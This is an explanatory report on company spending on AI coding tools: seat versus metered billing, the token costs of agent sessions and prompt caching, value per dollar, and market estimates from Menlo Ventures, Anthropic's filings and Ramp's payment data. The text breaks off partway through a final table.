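# Company spending on AI coding tools: whether it is rising or falling, and what each dollar buys

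## How AI coding tools are billed, and what value per dollar means

AI coding tools use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write, edit, explain and test code. GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the best known. Companies buy them for their software developers, and by late 2026 programming had become the largest use of AI in business. Analysts and managers disagree about whether spending on these tools is rising or falling, and about what companies get for the money. They disagree partly because sellers charge in different ways, and the same monthly sum can pay for very different amounts of work.

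### Suggestions, chat and agents

Developers use AI coding tools in three ways. As a developer types, the tool can suggest the next line or lines based on the code around the cursor, and the developer accepts or ignores the suggestion. In chat, the developer asks a question or describes a problem, and the model answers with an explanation or code. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as "fix the failing test". It searches the project, edits files, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again, over many steps and with little or no human help.

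Coding agents process far more text than coding chats or single coding questions. Language models read and write in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and sellers measure usage in tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents built on eight models attempt 500 real problem reports from public software projects, four times each, and compared their token counts with those of coding chats and single coding questions. An agent's task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat of several rounds, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, and their successors often need fewer steps. Even if an agent used two-thirds fewer tokens, its task would still take about 400 times as many as a chat.

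### Seats and meters

A company can pay for AI coding tools by seat or by usage. A seat subscription is a fixed monthly fee for each user, usually with a limit on use. Under metered billing, the company pays for the tokens its developers use. The seller sets one rate for input tokens (the text that goes into the model), a much lower rate for cached input (text the model has recently processed) and a higher rate for output tokens (the text the model writes). OpenAI explains to customers that the total charge is the sum of each token count multiplied by its rate.

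Under a seat subscription, the seller carries the risk of heavy use. That risk was small while Copilot mostly finished lines of code, and it grew once customers began to run agents. GitHub (2026) said it moved Copilot to usage-based billing on 1 June 2026 because a quick chat question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount, and GitHub had absorbed much of the difference in running costs. Bai and colleagues reach a similar view from their measurements: a flat fee works for chat because a typical user consumes a bounded number of tokens, which does not hold for agents.

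The large sellers now combine seat subscriptions with metered billing. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises*, a Copilot Business seat at $19 a month came with 1,900 credits worth one cent each, which chat and agents use up at the metered rates. Suggestions while typing stay unlimited. A company pools its credits, so heavy and light users on 100 seats share 190,000 credits. When those run out, the company either pays for more or has its developers wait until the next month. Anthropic's team plans give each member a Claude Code allowance that refills over five-hour and weekly periods and isn't metered in dollars, while customers who connect through its programming interface pay per token. OpenAI's Codex rate card also combines plan limits with metered billing, and standard business seats use up their plan limits first.

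The mix of seat and metered billing makes spending figures harder to interpret. If developers double their use, a company's bill doubles under metered billing but stays the same under seat billing, as long as they remain within their limits. A company that moves from seats to metered billing can therefore see its payments jump in a month when its developers worked exactly as before.

### Inside an agent's session

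An agent has two parts: a language model on the seller's servers, and a program on the developer's machine that opens files and runs commands at the model's request. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the program sends it the whole conversation every time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* traces a small repair, one failing test, through five requests:

1. The program sends its standing instructions, the project's notes and the developer's message. The model replies with a request to read the test file.
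2. The program adds that file to the conversation and sends everything again. The model asks for the file that the test checks.
3. The program adds the second file and sends everything again. The model replies with an edit.
4. The program makes the edit, records the result and sends everything again. The model asks to run the tests.
5. The program adds the test output and sends everything a fifth time. The tests have passed, and the model writes a short summary.

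A typical step therefore uses tens of thousands of input tokens and a few hundred output tokens. An output token costs about five times as much as an input token, because the model processes incoming text in one pass but has to run again for every token it writes. Input still makes up most of the bill unless the seller discounts repeated text.

That discount comes from prompt caching. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the seller's computers load their stored work instead of repeating it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the charge for storing new text for five minutes as 1.25 times the ordinary input price. Reading stored text back costs a tenth of the input price on most models, and a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells for long-running coding work.

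Suppose a session has 50 steps. The first request contains 20,000 tokens, each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before, and the model writes 500 tokens per step. The fiftieth request contains 118,000 tokens. The 50 requests total 3.45 million input tokens, of which only 118,000 are distinct text and the other 3.33 million are repeats. The model writes 25,000 tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the list prices of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the session costs about $10.70. If the seller bills repeated text at a tenth of the input price, the cost falls to about $1.70. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the current list prices of Claude Opus 5.5 per million tokens: $4 for input, $20 for output, $5 for storing new text and 20 cents for re-reading it.

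| Part of the session | Tokens | Cost at $3 and $15 | Cost on Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 118,000 | $0.35 | $0.59 |
| Re-read text | 3,332,000 | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Text the model writes | 25,000 | $0.38 | $0.50 |
| Total with caching | 3,475,000 | $1.73 | $1.76 |
| Total without caching | 3,475,000 | $10.73 | $14.30 |

Opus 5.5 has higher list prices for input and output, yet the cached session costs almost the same because it discounts re-read text more. The list price is a poor guide to what a customer pays. Dividing $1.76 by 3.475 million tokens gives an effective price of about 51 cents per million, about an eighth of the $4 list price. Caching cuts the bill, but according to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making agents cheaper to run, it does not reduce the number of tokens the model processes. Charts of token consumption and spending can therefore look quite different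 for the same month.

The savings depend on an unbroken session. If the developer changes model during the session, or returns after the stored text has expired, the seller has to process the whole conversation again. After step 50 of the example, a break longer than five minutes raises the charge from about 2 cents for re-reading the stored text to 59 cents for storing it again.

The number of steps matters even more, because every step repeats all earlier ones and total input therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Extending the example to 100 steps raises its input from 3.45 million tokens to 11.9 million, while cutting it to 25 steps lowers the input to 1.1 million, less than a third. A model that needs fewer steps can therefore be cheaper than its price suggests. In a testimonial on Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page, a customer says Opus 5.5 solved more command-line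 tasks than its predecessor in less than half the steps, which would cut the input by well over half.

Sellers' own examples can understate what a session costs. Anthropic's price list includes a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 that costs 58 cents, but that figure is based on 50,000 input tokens, which the 50-step session passes on its third step. The agents in Bai and colleagues' experiment commonly used millions of tokens.

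Cost also varies between sessions, even on the same problem. When Bai and colleagues ran one agent four times on one problem, the most expensive run used on average about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents repeatedly opened and edited the same files. The eight models also used more tokens on the 100 problems they all failed than on the 230 they all solved, and under metered billing the customer pays for failures too. Neither human judgements of difficulty nor the models' own forecasts predicted token use well. The correlation between the models' forecasts and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and the forecasts were consistently too low.

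Other measurements show that rework uses many tokens. *Tokenomics* (2026), which studied several agents working together as a software team, found that the review stage used the most tokens, more than the initial coding. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) draws on an experiment by Wu, Anderson and Guha, who gave five models the same problems in four programming languages. The models used more tokens in the less familiar languages, where they repeatedly produced code that would not compile. Running several agents at once also multiplies token use. Anthropic estimates that a team of Claude Code agents, each planning its own part, uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session. A large token count may therefore mean that a company is getting a lot done, or that its agents are repeating work without making progress.

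### Why spending and prices can move apart

All of these quantities fit into one identity:

spending = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

Spending equals tokens used times price per token exactly if the price is the effective price, meaning total dollars divided by total tokens. This also holds for seats. A developer who uses 10 million tokens in a month on a $19 seat pays $1.90 per million, and one who uses 38 million pays 50 cents per million. Extra use of the seat lowers the effective price but does not change spending.

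Because the four factors multiply, the total can rise even when one of them falls. The figures below are invented and describe one company in three different months.

| | Users | Tasks per user | Tokens per task | Price per million tokens | Spending | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 20 | 0.5 million | $2.00 | $2,000 | $1.00 |
| June | 150 | 40 | 3 million | $0.50 | $9,000 | $1.50 |
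| December | 200 | 50 | 2 million | $0.25 | $5,000 | $0.50 |

Between January and June the price of a token falls by three quarters, but spending rises four and a half times. More developers use the tools, and they hand over more tasks. Each task also takes six times as many tokens because developers have moved from chat to agents, so the cost per task rises despite the lower token price. Between June and December the number of users grows, the number of tasks rises by two thirds, and total token use rises from 18 billion to 20 billion, though tokens per task fall. Spending still falls by 44 percent because the price of a token halves.

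When the effective price halves, total token use has to double for spending to stay level. Anthropic released its most capable public model at $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement. That is a cut of a fifth, so customers who respond by using more than 25 percent more tokens will spend more than they did before.

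The factors also influence one another. Cheaper tokens make it reasonable to try an agent on tasks that were not worth the money before, and more capable models lead people to assign longer tasks.

### Value per dollar

Value per dollar is the worth of the useful output divided by its full cost, which includes the price of the tool and the time people spend directing it, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. Sellers tend to use a narrower definition. When OpenAI promised "more useful work per dollar" from its GPT-6 Astra model, it meant fewer tokens, fewer retries and a lower cost per task. That is a sensible way to compare two models, but it leaves out the time developers spend reading the results.

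The omission is usually large. In a second invented example, a developer's hour costs the company $90, and one kind of task takes an hour by hand. An agent attempts it for $1.76, the cost of the cached Opus 5.5 session. The developer spends 20 minutes per attempt, worth $30, writing the instruction and checking the result. Half the attempts succeed. Each attempt costs $31.76, so each success costs $63.52, counting the failures. The company gets $90 of work for that, or about $1.42 per dollar.

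Halving the price of tokens raises this figure only slightly, to $1.46. Shortening the developer's part from 20 minutes to 15 raises it to about $1.85. If only one attempt in three succeeds, the cost per success exceeds $95 and the company would do better without the agent. Anthropic reports that Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, which is less than three hours of work at the same wage. Token costs matter more when agents run for a long time. *Beyond Code Generation* reports that early runs on the SWE-Marathon benchmark averaged 27.2 million tokens, which would cost about $14 at the effective price in the example, and far more without caching.

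The value of the output is harder to measure than its cost. The $90 in the example assumes that the company would otherwise have paid a developer to do the task. Much of the work people give to agents is work that nobody would have done by hand, and it may be worth much less than the hour it would have taken. GitHub now shows Copilot customers their credit consumption next to cost per developer, share of payroll and the number of pull requests (proposed sets of code edits) per month. A manager can use those figures to see what a code change costs, but not whether it earned the company anything.

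An average can also hide the return on the latest dollar. A company may get excellent value from the first $50 a month it spends on each developer and almost none from the next $200. Similarly, in Bai and colleagues' runs, success stopped improving while the token count kept rising. The return on the latest dollar is what matters to a manager deciding whether to raise or cut a budget.

Discussions of AI coding budgets often confuse the level of spending, its growth and its return. The level is the amount spent over a stated period, such as the dollars that companies paid in October. Growth is the change in that amount from one period to the next, and it can slow while the level keeps rising. If a company's yearly spending goes from $1 million to $2 million to $3 million, its growth rate halves from 100 to 50 percent. The return compares the value of the work with its full cost, so it can't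 be calculated from the level or the growth rate alone. The invented company in the table spent 44 percent less in December than in June and finished two thirds more tasks. If those tasks were worth as much as the earlier ones and took no more of its developers' time to check, its return rose while its spending fell.

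## Market estimates and the sellers' own revenue

The best-known estimate of what companies spend on AI coding tools is $34.0 billion. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published it on 3 November 2026 in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. The figure is an annualised run-rate, meaning the pace of spending in September 2026 multiplied up to a full year. Some press accounts treat it as a year's spending, but companies paid far less than that over the preceding twelve months.

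### How Menlo Ventures arrived at $34 billion

Menlo combined a survey with a bottom-up model of the market. Between 8 and 26 September 2026, the polling company Morning Consult questioned nearly 400 US decision-makers, who together oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. According to the previous edition, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), Menlo builds the model by sorting AI companies by sector and type, then estimating their revenue from public information, press reports and market analysis. Few private companies publish accounts, so part of the total is informed guesswork.

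Coding makes up 44 percent of Menlo's $77.3 billion estimate for AI applications, more than any other category. The table gives Menlo's 2026 figures and the 2025 values that its growth multiples imply.

| Part of the coding market | 2025 | September 2026, annualised | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | about $1 billion | $24.0 billion | roughly 25-fold |
| All other coding tools | about $3.5 billion | $10.1 billion | 2.9-fold |
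| Total | about $4.4 billion | $34.0 billion | 7.7-fold |

Claude Code and Codex account for almost four fifths of the increase. The other tools nearly tripled their sales over the same period, so the two leaders did not grow only by taking their rivals' customers.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its website congratulates the company on its stock market listing. It also owns part of OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models that supplied Menlo's data on agent traffic. Menlo therefore stands to gain if people believe that spending is growing fast and flowing to Anthropic. Anthropic's own accounts show even faster growth than Menlo's coding estimate, which supports the finding that spending is rising. Menlo's estimate of each seller's share depends more on its own judgement.

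The growth is also uneven across customers. THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) notes that the average company surveyed spent 4.7 times as much on AI of all kinds as a year earlier, while the median company spent 2.2 times as much. A small group of very heavy spenders pulls the average up. The share of companies that pay for AI rose only from 55 to 65 percent.

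Readers of the study disagree about which countries it covers. The survey is American, but sellers' revenue usually includes foreign customers. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (2026) treats Menlo's 2025 total as US spending, while Yue's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (2026), a Chinese account of the new edition, calls the 2026 total worldwide. Dividing the $34 billion by the number of American developers could therefore overstate spending per developer.

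### A September pace, read as a year's total

As THE Journal points out, Menlo's methodology describes its revenue figures as annualised run-rates. Yue likewise gives the $24 billion for Claude Code and Codex as an annualised amount. However, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) presents the coding figure as money spent in 2026, and SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) does the same with Menlo's $176.8 billion total for all enterprise AI. Menlo's summary encourages this reading by saying that spending surged from $33 billion to $177 billion "in just one year".

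When spending is growing this fast, the gap between the pace and the total is large. If the annual pace rises at a steady rate from *a* to *b* over twelve months, the money paid in those months is:

total = (*b* − *a*) ÷ ln(*b* ÷ *a*)

With *a* at $4.4 billion and *b* at $34.0 billion, the total is about $14.5 billion, less than half the headline figure. This assumes that growth was smooth and that $4.4 billion was the pace in September 2025.

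That second assumption may be wrong. Menlo's 2025 edition gives the amount companies "spent" in 2025, which suggests a total for the calendar year. If so, the 7.7-fold rise is measured from a year's average to a later month's pace and covers more than thirteen months of growth. Under steady growth, spending would rise about sixfold in exactly twelve months.

The same confusion affects reports about single companies. Quartz (2026) compared Anthropic's run-rate of $47 billion in May 2026 with $10 billion of "annual revenue" the year before. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was about $2.5 billion, so it would have needed $7.5 billion in the last three months to reach $10 billion. It took in only $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it was much larger. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) puts the run-rate at the end of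 2025 at $9 billion, or $750 million a month. Three months at that rate would bring in $2.25 billion, so revenue for all of 2025 was probably below $5 billion, about half of what Quartz reported.

### Why the 2025 total fell from $37 billion to $33 billion

Menlo's two editions give different totals for companies' spending on generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) in 2025. The December 2025 edition gives $37 billion, made up of $19 billion for applications, $12.5 billion for direct access to models through a programming interface (API), $1.5 billion for supporting infrastructure and $4.0 billion for infrastructure used to train models. The 2026 edition gives $33 billion.

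The difference matches the training line exactly. The new edition counts "deployment" spending, the money customers pay to use AI, and puts the cost of developing models in a separate total. The 2024 figure changed in the same way, from $11.5 billion to $8.5 billion. Menlo seems to have narrowed its definition without changing its estimate of customer spending in 2025. Dividing the new $176.8 billion by the old $37 billion gives 4.8-fold growth for the whole market, but the like-for-like figure is 5.4-fold.

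Menlo counts coding as an application, so removing the training line should not affect it, but the 2025 figure for coding rose from $4.0 billion in the old edition to about $4.4 billion in the new one. In the old edition, coding grew 7.3-fold, from $550 million in 2024 to $4.0 billion in 2025. On Menlo's yearly figures, coding grew about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, from a base seven times as large, though yearly figures can't show a slowdown within the year.

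### New budgets and the "$1.70" return

Menlo asked survey respondents which budgets funded their additional AI spending. According to SaaStr, 55 percent came from new budget, 22 percent from software budgets and about 23 percent from labour and other budgets. The answers cover all enterprise AI, so the mix for coding could differ.

The survey answers suggest that most AI spending is new spending and a smaller part replaces other purchases, which fits a rising market. A company that moves money from its labour budget to AI has already saved on labour, but one that spends new money has to earn it back through more or better output. The answers do not show whether companies have done so.

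Menlo also reports that every dollar spent on developing models in 2026 generates $1.70 of revenue. Yue gives the amounts behind this figure as $176.8 billion of annualised deployment spending divided by $102.5 billion of annualised spending on model development. The ratio compares what AI sellers take in with what they invest in new models, so it doesn't measure the return that customers get. It isn't a profit margin either, because it leaves out the cost of running those models for customers.

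The ratio can even mislead buyers. If every seller raised its prices by 10% and customers bought the same amount, the ratio would rise from $1.70 to $1.87, although each customer's dollar would buy less. If half the customers got nothing useful from their tools but kept paying, the ratio would stay at $1.70.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts to sell shares to the public. It filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 and added third-quarter figures on 2 November. The interim figures are unaudited, but they record revenue actually earned in each period. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the quarterly results. The first-quarter figure in the table is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

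| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added | Annualised (quarter × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | | $5.5 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | | | $18.9 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion | $46.2 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion | $67.8 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier, but the company added a fifth less revenue than in the second quarter. Growth also slowed within the quarter. The run-rate rose from $47 billion in May to the $65 billion that Anthropic reported for the end of July. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) compares that figure with the quarter's average and infers that revenue grew by only about 3 to 4 percent a month in August and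 September, which would be 40 to 60 percent over a year.

Price cuts explain part of the slowdown. SaaStr cites an estimate by the financial website ZeroHedge, based on its reading of the filing, that lower prices reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without that reduction, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion, or 52 percent instead of 47. That is still less than the $6.8 billion added in the second quarter, so price cuts would account for about two fifths of the decline in added revenue. Even this share may be too high, because the calculation assumes that customers would have bought as many tokens at the old prices.

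Existing customers brought in most of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that its customers of a year earlier now pay about nine times as much. If the measure covered every customer, those customers would account for roughly three quarters of third-quarter revenue. Over the twelve months to September 2026, more than 1,900 customers each brought in over $1 million, including about 250 that each brought in over $10 million.

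These totals include far more than programming. Anthropic also sells chat subscriptions to businesses and consumers, and tokens that customers use in their own products. The filing contains one clue about coding. SaaStr reports that Enterprise plan users who did not use Claude Code averaged under $75 a month, while the heaviest 5 percent of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500.

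### Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor

Public figures for individual coding tools are scarcer and less reliable than those in Anthropic's accounts. The investment site inter.capital puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. The February figure is about 13 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue for that quarter.

Menlo estimates that Claude Code and Codex had combined annualised revenue of $24 billion in September. Rojas describes Claude Code as well ahead of Codex, without giving its exact share. If Claude Code took between half and two thirds, its revenue would be $12 billion to $16 billion a year, or 18 to 24 percent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. A rise to that level from 13 percent is plausible for a product that Anthropic's customers were adopting quickly. This fit with Anthropic's revenue does not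 confirm the estimate, though, because Menlo checks its model against published accounts where it can. The remaining $8 billion to $12 billion would belong to OpenAI's Codex.

GitHub Copilot's revenue is harder to isolate because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, whose AI revenue Dubach records as one combined figure of $37 billion a year before deductions for resale. Menlo attributes 96 percent of coding spending to "AI-native" companies, those founded to sell AI, which leaves about $1.4 billion for established software companies. If Menlo still counts Copilot among the established products, as it did in 2025, then by its estimate Copilot's annualised revenue is at most $1.4 billion. Copilot, the first of these tools to reach a mass market, would now have no more than 4 percent of that market.

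Cursor, a code editor now owned by SpaceX, claimed a run-rate of $2 billion in the spring of 2026, according to Dubach. That is about a fifth of the $10.1 billion that Menlo assigns to coding tools other than Claude Code and Codex. Cursor made the claim several months before Menlo's estimate, and Dubach lists it among the private-company figures that no public filing supports.

### Counting the same dollar twice

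Adding up sellers' revenue can give a larger total than customers paid. In a hypothetical example, a company pays Cursor $100 for a month of coding help. Cursor pays Anthropic $60 for tokens from its models, and Anthropic pays $30 to rent the computers that run them. The three sellers record $190 of revenue between them, but the customer spent $100. All coding tools that rely on other companies' models have costs of this kind.

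The $34 billion figure for coding mostly avoids double counting because it adds payments for Claude Code and Codex to payments for other coding tools, and each of those is a separate purchase by a customer. Adding Anthropic's whole revenue to Cursor's would count the tokens Cursor buys from Anthropic twice.

Menlo's $176.8 billion total is more exposed to double counting because it includes both applications and the API spending that many of them depend on. The 2025 edition's method section mentions no deduction for what application companies pay model makers, so some of the total's growth may come from counting the same customer's dollar twice.

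In a rough comparison, Menlo's estimates can just about be reconciled with Anthropic's accounts. Subtracting the $77.3 billion for applications from Menlo's total leaves $99.5 billion for APIs and infrastructure. If infrastructure is still about a tenth of that, as in 2025, API spending is about $89 billion, and the 55 percent that Menlo assigns to Anthropic is $49 billion. Adding half of the $24 billion for the two coding agents, as Claude Code's share, brings the sum to $61 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue is $67.8 billion, so only about $7 billion would be left for all Claude chat subscriptions, business and consumer. A larger share for Claude Code would make the figures hard to reconcile.

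Double counting also arises when cloud companies resell models. If a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Amazon may record the whole payment as revenue or only its commission, depending on whether accounting rules treat Amazon or Anthropic as the seller. Dubach subtracts $11 billion for overlap between Microsoft and OpenAI, and $7 billion for overlap between Anthropic and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. The $7 billion is Dubach's own assumption.

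Category boundaries can also lower the coding figure. If a company's developers run a free, open-source coding agent and the company pays Anthropic directly for the tokens, Menlo would count that money as API spending. The $34 billion covers only coding products, so the full cost of having AI write software is probably higher.

### How far definitions move the total

The choice of definition matters even more for "enterprise AI" as a whole. Dubach compared four widely quoted totals for 2025, and the largest was 40 times the smallest.

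| Source | Total for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | $37 billion | Generative AI that companies deliberately buy |
| Dubach's sum of 68 sellers | $100 billion to $135 billion | AI revenue and run-rates worldwide, with adjustments for overlap |
| IDC, a market research firm | $307 billion | AI systems worldwide, including hardware and services sold with them |
| Gartner, a market research firm | $1,478 billion | All AI-related spending, including the full price of devices with AI features |

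A $1,200 phone whose camera has an AI filter adds $1,200 to Gartner's total and nothing to IDC's. Neither figure is much help in estimating what a software team pays for its tools. Dubach also works from each total to the next by subtracting the items that the narrower definition excludes, but the deductions listed between Gartner and IDC come to about $1.09 trillion, some $80 billion short of the actual gap. Dubach concedes that the close match with Menlo's figure at the end is partly coincidence.

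Dubach finds $21.2 billion of disclosed revenue from AI applications, close to Menlo's $19 billion for 2025. But Dubach attributes $17.5 billion of it to established public software companies and only $3.7 billion to young AI companies, whereas Menlo gives young companies 63 percent of the market. Part of the difference is probably due to classification, since Menlo counts business subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude as startup applications, while Dubach appears to place most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in a separate layer for models.

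Dubach's calculation stops at 17 May 2026 and includes $19 billion a year for Anthropic, based on remarks by its chief executive. By the end of that month, Anthropic had disclosed a run-rate of $47 billion. That change alone would add $28 billion to the sum of sellers' revenue.

Dubach also calculated a stricter total for lenders, based on regulatory filings and executives' public statements, of between $63 billion and $73 billion. It excluded Anthropic's run-rate because that was a private company's claim. Anthropic's filing now shows revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, before any deduction for resale. That is more than half of Dubach's lower bound for the entire industry.

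## What companies' payment records show month by month

Buyers' payment records come out monthly and some identify the department that spent the money, whereas sellers' accounts appear quarterly and combine programming with every other use of AI. Ramp (2026), a US company that issues corporate cards and pays its customers' bills, compiles such payment records into the Ramp AI Index. In the index, AI spending grew very quickly until July 2026, dipped in August and reached a new peak in October, only slightly above the old one. Engineering teams, which account for most of the spending, spent less in October than at their summer high, although they were using more tokens.

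### What Ramp counts

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US firms. Ramp's software reads the receipts and bills that customers upload and identifies AI purchases by seller name and line item. According to TechInformed (2026), Ramp includes subscriptions to language models and coding agents, tokens bought through an API, and rented GPUs and other computing infrastructure. Ramp relaunched the index in 2026 with *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which announced separate tracking of subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens and APIs.

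Those three categories describe how a firm pays, so they don't separate programming from other uses of AI. A company whose developers use Claude Code may pay for it through a general Claude subscription or by the token, so the same work can fall into different categories. Ramp's newer breakdown by department comes closer to measuring what software teams spend.

Ramp reports AI spending per employee for the median firm that pays for AI, the median firm in the top 10 percent of paying firms, and the median firm in the top 1 percent. It divides spending by all employees, including those who never use an AI tool. If 56.8 percent of 85,000 firms pay for AI, the top 1 percent contains about 480 firms. Small companies that buy tokens to run their own AI products can easily reach this group, because they have few employees and their customers' use adds to the bill. The top-1-percent figure is therefore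 a poor benchmark for what a developer's tools should cost.

Token volumes come from a different, smaller sample of customers that let a Ramp product import their usage and billing data from AI sellers. Ramp says this sample does not represent all the AI spending it sees, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* adds that the sample leans towards technology firms. Ramp also sells that product as a way to control AI bills, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Its index still has an advantage over surveys because it records payments and doesn't rely on a manager's memory.

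### Rapid growth, then a stall

Businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). That is about 24 percent a month. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found no other spending category that grew nearly as fast. It also describes companies moving from seat contracts to token billing, so some of the 13-fold rise was money firms had previously spent on seats, and total AI spending must have grown more slowly.

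The heaviest spenders kept up a similar pace in the first half of 2026. *美企前1%大戶月砸萬美元！每名員工AI支出暴增三倍* (Fang, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the index, puts October's figure for the top 1 percent at about three times January's, which implies roughly $3,400 per employee in January. Ramp's latest estimate for July is $9,873, so spending per employee in this group grew by an average of nearly 20 percent a month over those six months. OpenAI's enterprise revenue also rose 32 percent from June to July, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar, quoted in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

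Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) shows that the top-1-percent figure fell 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. Ramp suggested that holidays were one cause, as many engineers take time off in August and it had seen similar dips around November and December. It also suggested that AI had become cheaper, and that firms may not have bought enough extra tokens to offset the lower price.

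Holidays could account for much of a one-month fall in spending. SaaStr puts the dip over the December holidays at about 20 percent for two weeks, which would lower the month's spending by about 9 percent. But engineers were back at work in September, and the top 1 percent still spent 3.1 percent less than in July, a shortfall that price cuts explain better than holidays do.

Ramp published its next issue, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, on 14 October. Xu's Chinese article about it, *AI交易裂缝扩大*, reports that spending on tokens hardly grew in August or September. In early October it set a record, but only 1.5 percent above the August peak. On 11 November, Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending for the whole of October had risen 1.65 percent from September to a new peak. At that rate, spending would grow about 22 percent in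 a year, whereas token spending had grown 13-fold in the year to January.

Other October figures look stronger because they compare single weeks, and weekly numbers swing too widely to show a trend. Between the week ending 25 September and the week ending 23 October, total spending in Ramp's token sample rose 8.9 percent and the number of tokens rose 37.1 percent. Anthropic's share of the spending rose from 51.3 to 60.5 percent, so spending on its models rose about 28 percent while spending on OpenAI's fell about 14 percent. Over the whole month, however, Kharazian reports that token spending rose 0.5 percent on Anthropic's models and 2.1 percent on OpenAI's.

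AI's share of the firms' non-payroll spending also stopped rising, at least for a month, falling from 5.96 percent in August to 5.77 percent in September. AI spending per employee rose in all three of Ramp's groups over the same month, so the firms' other non-payroll spending apparently grew faster.

### Why the top-1-percent figures seem to disagree

Kharazian reports that the top 1 percent spent $10,200 per employee in October, up 9 percent. That figure is not comparable with August's $7,205, because Ramp has revised its estimates for earlier months. Comparing them would wrongly suggest a 42 percent rise in two months.

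| Month in 2026 | First published | Latest estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400 | $9,873 | +33% |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 | +19% |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,360 | −2% |
| October | $10,199 | | |

The latest September figure in the table is calculated from October's level and growth rate. Spending rose 9 percent to $10,199 in October, which implies about $9,360 for September, although Ramp had first published $9,568. Measured from that first figure, October's rise would be 6.6 percent. The September figure for Ramp's median firm is also lower than the one first published. Kharazian puts that firm's October spending at $16.32, up 93 cents, which implies $15.39 for September, compared with $15.70 first given in the index.

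Ramp revised its July estimate at least twice. In September it raised the estimate from about $7,400 to about $8,000 because more July transactions had reached its records. Such delays are normal, since companies often receive and pay a bill weeks after they use the service. By early November the estimate had risen to $9,873.

The second increase was more than three times as large as the first, even though July was further in the past, so late bills alone probably do not explain it. Ramp's sample grew from more than 70,000 firms in the summer to more than 85,000 in the autumn, so the top 1 percent was drawn from a different set of firms. Ramp had also changed its methods at the relaunch to capture more of what large companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic. It warns that estimates for such a small group are volatile and may change again.

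The latest estimates still show that spending by the heaviest spenders fell 13 percent in August. It rose 9 to 12 percent in September, depending on which September figure is used, and in October it was about 3 percent above July. Roytburg, writing in September with only the early figures, described their spending as "tapering off". The revisions weaken that description, but they don't show a return to the growth of the spring.

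A 9 percent rise at the top also seems too large for a total that grew 1.65 percent. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. If all those businesses had spent 9 percent more, that revenue would have risen by at least 7 percent unless everyone else had cut back, but it rose far less in Ramp's data.

The discrepancy arises because the published figure is a median, the spending of the firm in the middle of the group. Suppose three firms spend $5,000, $9,400 and $30,000 per employee, and only the middle firm increases its spending, to $10,200. The median rises by almost 9 percent, but the sum of the three figures rises by less than 2 percent. The group's membership also changes from month to month, so a higher median does not show that the same companies are spending more.

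### A few hundred firms pay most of the bill

In October the firm in the middle of the top 1 percent spent about 625 times as much per employee as the median firm. The last column shows what a company with 100 employees would spend at each rate.

| Firms that pay for AI | Per employee in October | Change from September | Monthly bill with 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | up $0.93 | $1,632 |
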